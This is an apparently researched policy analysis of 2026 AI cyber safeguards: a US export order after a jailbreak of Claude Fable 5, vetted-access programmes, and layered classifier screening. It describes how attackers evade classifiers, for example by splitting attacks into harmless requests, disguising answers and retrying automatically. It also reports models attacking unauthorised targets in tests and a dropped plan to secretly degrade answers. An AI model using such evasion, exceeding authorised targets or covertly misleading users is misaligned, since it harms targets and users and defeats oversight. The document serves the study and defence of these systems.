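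Anthropic called the findings minor. It tried the same tasks on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, attackers could still get everything this jailbreak had offered from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

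The government's concern went beyond those particular flaws. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too risky to distribute widely. If the safeguards failed in one place, officials could reasonably wonder whether they might fail elsewhere. Anthropic answered that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities.

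Anthropic also argued that no provider can currently promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It wrote that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a convincing argument against requiring zero jailbreaks, but it leaves open how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. The government could tolerate narrow jailbreaks and still act on a universal one.

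Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

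Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a model this capable. But outsiders can't tell whether the government reasoned that way without seeing what CAISI told Lutnick before he signed the letter.

### Defenders and foreign rivals

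The order cut off security teams that were using the models but did not affect attackers who relied on other models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies with access to Mythos had been looking for vulnerabilities and testing their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. Axios reported just over 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Some worked for companies that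 wanted the models back, but they were also well placed to judge how serious the reported flaws were.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order. She wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*.

The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. A Japanese lab promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The marketing probably was a response, but Z.ai can't have built a model in a day. Customers who moved their work to foreign models and stayed there after 1 July would be better evidence of lasting damage.

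### What Congress asked

Members of Congress from both parties were wary of the order, though not all opposed it. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI cyber abilities as a security matter but warned against putting American companies and defenders at a disadvantage, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that political appointees were making decisions that experts should make.

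On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models on the market had the same capability, what it would take to restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

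Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't follow the same process as licence applications. His explanation accounts for the form of the order, but it is a less complete answer to the question about emerging technologies, which concerns a separate provision of the act.

### A recall without published criteria

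The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Anthropic wasn't the only target, though. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. That request came before a full launch, whereas the order to Anthropic shut down a product already in use. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can judge whether the two companies deserved different treatment.

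An article in War on the Rocks argues that the process failed even if the government was right about the technical danger, because there was no trusted procedure for testing Amazon's claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. The outcome supports this view, since a better filter and a list of approved users resolved the case. The government could have demanded both, with a short deadline, before imposing a worldwide ban. The main counterargument is Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, though a written procedure would have left a record of what each side offered.

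Published criteria would need some measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As of 30 June, it scored a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A government that adopted such a scale would want its own testers to do the scoring, since developers benefit from low scores.

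In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and for a way to appeal. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner published their letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). As of early December, no agency appears to have published such criteria. The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 remains secret. A November rule, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with chips and the data centres that rent them out.

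The Commerce Department has kept the option of issuing a similar order. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

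## Releasing a model only to vetted users

Vetted access means releasing a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It falls between withholding the model and opening it to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, for example, became available again in June 2026 to a list of organisations that the Commerce Department had approved. Anthropic had kept its own list since April.

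In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises it, the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. Developers can do this with any model that stays on their servers. In 2026 they went further and began sorting their users and giving some of them a model that refuses fewer requests.

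AI developers have limited models to vetted users mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A tester hired by a hospital to probe its network will ask for a working exploit, and so will a criminal. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart. Anthropic's public models therefore block most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August.

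### Project Glasswing and what replaced it

Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own code for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access.

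In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work, and that to its knowledge no developer had yet built them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that favoured strength over precision. They blocked even routine defensive work, so defenders still needed another way to get access to the model for that work.

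On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the combined programme's three tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ in how much the safeguards let a user do.

Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by then, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The June figure, a tenth of that, counted only serious flaws.

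Restricting access to Mythos also limits its use in biology, where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports gains for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals, so a vaccine researcher who wants to use the model has no obvious way to get access through it.

### Getting into OpenAI's programme, and losing access

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it.

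Adults with an eligible paid plan can apply for Blue, as can organisations. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few individuals have it as an exception.

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access go through government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. When an organisation applies, the person submitting the application vouches for its accuracy and then completes an identity check, and OpenAI verifies basic company information.

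An applicant's purpose is harder to check than their identity. Applicants describe the security work they plan to do, and OpenAI's contract allows them to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI has little way of confirming that permission for each server a customer's agent attacks, so it relies heavily on the customer's word.

Approval changes less than an applicant might expect, because it depends on the model:

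| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

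Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves its training to refuse in place, so it makes almost no difference for requests like these. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, which is what OpenAI recommends it for. The dangerous step is from Blue to Red, and OpenAI sensibly requires stronger verification for it.

Relaxed safeguards are generally off by default, and on the newest models users must switch them on for a request. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface must come from approved network addresses, and OpenAI also lists monitoring among its controls. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's users similarly accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

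An individual user can lose OpenAI's approval by removing their last qualifying security key, and must then verify their identity again with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI's contract with organisations lets it suspend their access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. An organisation that breaks the terms must also cover resulting claims by third parties, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability don't apply.

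### Where vetting can fail

Unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month it launched. A developer can vet a partner thoroughly and still know little about the partner's suppliers, whose staff may use the same logins.

Giving more defenders access also raises the risk that an outsider gets in. Nobody has published the real rate of such breaches, but suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. With Glasswing's original 50 partners, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200 organisations, it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

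Security keys and approved network addresses help against outsiders with stolen passwords. They help less against a contractor who works inside a partner's network with a valid login. But an intruder who relies on a login can use the model only on its developer's servers, so the developer can cut them off, which it can't do to a thief who has copied the weights.

Vetting can also fail because of a developer's mistake. OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, which it called its own error. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told the users to reapply. Any harm was probably small because Blue adds so little for advanced attacks, but the same mistake in Red would be much more serious.

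Even when a vetted user is honest, their agent may attack targets they have not authorised. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by surrounding a hard task with services that were easy to break into. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none when it also had safety instructions. This is a big improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but GPT-6 Astra, on which the new model is based, had a clean record in similar tests before UK AISI found it carrying out a different kind of unauthorised attack.

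Vetting users also does little to stop attackers who can get past the safeguards on a comparable public model. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, though Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Astra is open to ordinary users with its safeguards on, so an attacker who gets past those safeguards has most of Cyber's ability without being vetted. The same was true of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

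### Who gains and who is left out

These programmes give security firms and large software companies a head start, but the volunteers who maintain much of the code those companies rely on may not get one. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) supports restricting the model but warns that independent maintainers will have automated discovery tools used on their code.

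Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. The researchers also found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shipped fixes for many of them, but a project run by two people in their spare time couldn't keep up with that many flaws.

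OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a programme for critical infrastructure and a free scanner for open-source projects that opt in. The scanner is a good answer to the access problem because maintainers get the findings without access to the model, so there is no login to steal, but it doesn't fix the code. Anthropic said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever.

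A head start for vetted users is only as useful as the repairs people finish before attackers have similar models. This is a reason to spend more on repairs, but a weak reason to release the model to everyone, since attackers would then get it on the same day as the maintainers.

The complaint about large incumbents is harder to answer. Glasswing's first members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. A security firm with GPT-6 Cyber can offer clients work that a rival without it can't. The research firm Gartner expects the market to reach $51.3 billion this year, nearly double last year's figure. OpenAI is pursuing that market itself and has hired a chief revenue officer with a background in security software. Under its rules, a purchase doesn't guarantee access, but OpenAI still decides whom to approve and sells to the people it approves.

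This can affect outside testers too. SpecterOps, which helped UK AISI build the Zero Energy range, was also an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and its chief technology officer praised the model in OpenAI's announcement. Nothing suggests that this influenced the range, but a firm whose daily work depends on OpenAI's approval has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Foreign institutions are not generally excluded. Anthropic said in June that its expansions would cover organisations overseas. But Daybreak isn't available in every region, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first after the nationality order. Size can also limit access. A lone researcher who develops exploits for legitimate reasons normally has to join an organisation to get Red access, however good their record.

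All of these complaints stem from a private company deciding who gets access. When OpenAI turns down an applicant at verification, it explains little about why and offers no outside appeal. Government selection isn't automatically better, since Executive Order 14409 gives no criteria for choosing its trusted partners either.

### Access tiers run by public bodies

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation USA, want public bodies to decide who may use which kinds of AI. National AI safety institutes would do this within their countries, and an international standards body would publish common criteria. The proposal has three tiers:

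- **AI for Learning** covers systems of deliberately limited ability. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable systems for research and business. Users would register, and the checks would tighten as capability rose.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, with logging and the possibility of losing access, and nobody could download the weights.

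A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four measures, and the highest score decides its tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model's tier is the highest of four scores: T_C for capability, T_A for autonomy, T_D for how serious the consequences could be in the field where people use it, and T_S for its declared use and demonstrated safety. A model with a capability score of 2 is still in the top tier if its autonomy score is 3. Using the maximum instead of an average prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous trait with harmless ones.

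Toh and Jain also set an upper limit on how broadly people may access a model, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloads). The limit falls as capability, autonomy and possible consequences rise, and it rises with demonstrated safety. They give no values for these effects, so a regulator would have to work out how much access to allow for a given model.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their frontier models to the public with safeguards, which they relax for approved users. Under the proposal, by contrast, only vetted organisations would get a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The autonomy measure would also move a system towards the top tier if it acts for long periods with delegated authority, even if its capability is moderate. Many ordinary coding agents fit that description, and their users would lose a tool they rely on. Restricting access would help most against misuse that safeguards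 can't stop.

A public body that vetted users would have no sales to protect and could apply one set of rules to every developer. But it would need far more staff than the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, and officials could drop an organisation from the list for political reasons. When companies do the vetting, a user refused by one can apply to another. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

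A more modest approach would follow banking, where governments write the rules on checking customers and banks carry out the checks. A public body could publish the criteria for access to restricted AI models and hear appeals, so that rejected applicants could complain to someone other than the seller. Developers would keep using the identity checks, security keys and network restrictions they already have, and ordinary users would keep access to the public models.

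## Screening what users ask and what models answer

Most customers of a frontier model are not vetted. They use the public version, and its developer relies on automatic checks to recognise harmful requests or answers. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is one such version. Like Fable 5, it differs from its Mythos counterpart only in its safeguards.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening for cyber requests, such as a request to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. In the first stage, a probe, which is a very small classifier, looks for signs of cyber-related work in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe can screen all traffic with little extra compute.

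If the probe flags the request, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked request. Anthropic says it tells users when this happens. The classifiers also check what the model writes for harmful content, so they can flag an answer even when the request seemed harmless.

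A model may still refuse a request that passes screening, because developers also train models to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the methods that members of this association of AI developers use or study. Developers show a model examples of good refusals and then reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This training changes how a model behaves but does not remove its dangerous knowledge, so a rephrased request can sometimes draw it out.

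Human review is the last stage of screening, if it is used at all. Reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software does, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

Companies combine these steps differently, and none publishes everything it does. The entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft below date from 2025.

| Step | Companies that have described using or building it |
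|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Probe on internal activity | Anthropic |
| Cheap filter for risky topics | OpenAI, in systems from 2025 |
| Trained classifier for requests and answers | Anthropic, Google (ShieldGemma), Meta (Llama Guard) |
| Monitoring that can stop an agent's activity | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Anthropic |
| Staff review of flagged content | Microsoft, for its Azure OpenAI service |

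Besides cyberattacks, Anthropic's classifiers flag biology, chemistry, distillation and the building of cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Fable 5. The current model, Fable 5.2, still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Why one classifier is not enough

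Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gets one billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second classifier then checks the flagged requests. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

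| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged at the first stage | 950 | About 1,000,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 900 | About 10,000 |

After the first stage, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If the service blocked every flagged request, it would turn away a million harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones. After the second stage, about one flag in 12 is correct, but about 50 more harmful requests get through.

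Screening in stages also saves money. The first classifier screens all traffic, so it should be cheap to run. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one only triggers a closer check. The second classifier can be slower and more accurate because it screens only a thousandth of the traffic.

The same arithmetic explains why companies use human reviewers sparingly. If the billion requests arrived in one day and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flag, checking the first stage's flags would take about 21,000 people working an eight-hour shift. Adding the second stage would reduce that to about 230. A large company could employ that many reviewers, but 11 of every 12 conversations they read would be innocent.

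The example looks better than a real system because it assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors and that an attacker tries only once. The same requests may fool both classifiers, in which case the second removes fewer errors. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. The hours that skilled attackers need to find a reliable way through are therefore often more informative than the share of bad requests a classifier blocks.

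### Constitutional classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the system from which Anthropic's present one descends. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. They had a language model generate many harmful and harmless examples from the list, then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the results, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier rescored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system could cut it off partway through.

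The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten forbidden questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

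The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter version and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The lighter version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the old design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model put it together, which the request classifier missed. Or they could get the answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question, which the answer classifier was not given. Such tricks often make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.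 The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that a determined attacker could find a trick that weakens the model less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost 50% more than the old pair, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it and later replaced that one with a probe. By their estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Its basic calculation is simple:

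p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word doesn't cause a harmless answer to be flagged. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

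Besides being faster, the probe made mistakes that overlapped less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also worked better than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. Reading a model's internal activity therefore appears to be one way to get layers of screening that don't all fail in the same cases.

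The study counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Cost relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
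| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly uses less compute. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the rate for the old design as they rebuilt it was only 0.073%.

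Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak, but one may still exist. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the second stage. A billion requests would lead to 55 million escalations and 500,000 refusals, far too many for people to check.

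### What the current safeguards stop

Training alone does not always stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without classifiers on plainly harmful requests in 16 areas, from violence to illegal drugs, and in seven languages. The model avoided helping in 94.67% of cases, slightly less often than recent predecessors. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the figure rose to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless but sensitive requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but still gave practical detail. In longer conversations, the model sometimes loosened limits it had set earlier.

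Classifiers add a lot of protection against cyberattacks. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic then used an AI attacker that could make 400 attempts, see which failed, and go back to try another route. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no success on more realistic ones. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 in a later version of the test.

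Opus 4.8 is also the model that takes over when Fable's classifiers block a cyber request. This fallback protects people because Opus 4.8 can do less damage, and it would stop protecting them if Anthropic switched to a fallback model with dangerous abilities.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). It also reports that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. These results can't be ranked against Anthropic's because each company chose its own attacks and definition of success.

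Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the normal safeguards were off because the company was testing the models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Even if that is right, a developer most often switches off such safeguards during its own experiments.

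Outside results vary by model. UK AISI jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, but Fable 5.1 held up better against three firms working with Anthropic:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.
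- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions. It also got the model to identify flaws in code, which Anthropic allows, but not to write a working exploit.

These are good results for a few days or weeks of work, but a criminal group or an intelligence service can spend months and needs only one method that works.

### Requests that could be either

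Some requests are harmful whoever sends them, but with many others the harm depends on the sender. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ they want to prevent. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. As with cybersecurity, the text of a request doesn't show who sent it, and someone with bad intentions can describe their work as vaccine research.

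Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It responds differently to each, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The sorting depends on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Anthropic says it prohibits ransomware and tools that wipe a victim's data because they help attackers far more than defenders. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let anyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those.

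This is a sensible guess about who is asking, but it is weakest for open-source software, where attackers can read the source code as easily as maintainers can. Anthropic accepted that risk to help defenders.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It says the jailbreak that led to the June export order reached only requests within that margin. With a wide margin, a small classifier failure exposes little harmful material, but honest users have more harmless requests blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

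An average does not show how much more often the filter interrupts a biologist than a novelist. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development. Researchers in those fields can now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

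Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but it becomes less reasonable the longer the filter lasts, because each more capable model gives the company a reason to widen the margin again, as it did for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity.

Users can at least see these blocks. Anthropic had planned to hide another safeguard in Fable 5, aimed at people developing frontier AI models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes the company's plan to make answers to these users less useful without telling them, for example by altering their prompts. Willison (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours.

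For a risk as uncertain as the one Anthropic had in mind, hidden safeguards do more harm than good. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it, and everyone else has to wonder whether a bad answer was an accident. The advantage of hiding a safeguard is that a visible block lets an attacker see which wording failed, and Anthropic's own AI attacker relies on that feedback.

### Harm in harmless pieces

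A classifier that judges each conversation correctly can still miss a harmful project. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's rules permit. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that were each educational or defensive, without giving Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When a request stated the aim, the safeguards blocked it.

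Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers used a second, less capable model for the steps that turned the pieces into a working exploit. Anthropic says each success took a lot of manual work. It expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, but reports no test of this. If it is wrong, Fable 5.1 contributed meaningfully to the exploits without breaking any of its rules.

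A stricter classifier would not solve this, because it would have to block small utilities and explanations of common flaws, which programmers need every day. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, where more of the purpose is visible. That helps when the whole project runs in one session, but only monitoring over time has a chance of connecting pieces spread over several sessions, accounts or companies.

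### Who checks the safeguards

Most testing of safeguards happens at the developer's invitation. Companies hire testing firms, pay bounties for jailbreaks, and let CAISI and UK AISI attack their safeguards before a launch. The public knows about CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5 only from Anthropic. Contracted testers also work within rules the developer writes. Anthropic used its own policy to decide which of Trajectory's 11 cases counted as failures. Its decisions seem fair, and it published enough detail for others to challenge them, but no outside body had to approve them.

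The Frontier Model Forum's member firms also decide for themselves which safeguards are sufficient against cyber risk, according to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Their rating scales differ a great deal. In the same week, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, though Anthropic added safeguards anyway.

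The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York don't set a minimum share of attacks that a safeguard must stop, or a limit on how many harmless requests it may block. Anthropic wrote its own compliance framework to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules.

Regulators would struggle to set a legal minimum for the share of attacks caught, because a developer could pass easily by training its classifier on the kinds of attack in the test. They could instead require that testers the developer doesn't choose attack the system for a set number of hours, and that the time taken to find the first universal jailbreak be published. They would also need the rate of wrongly blocked requests, since a company can make almost any safeguard look strong by refusing most requests.

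## Monitoring accounts over time and reporting users to authorities

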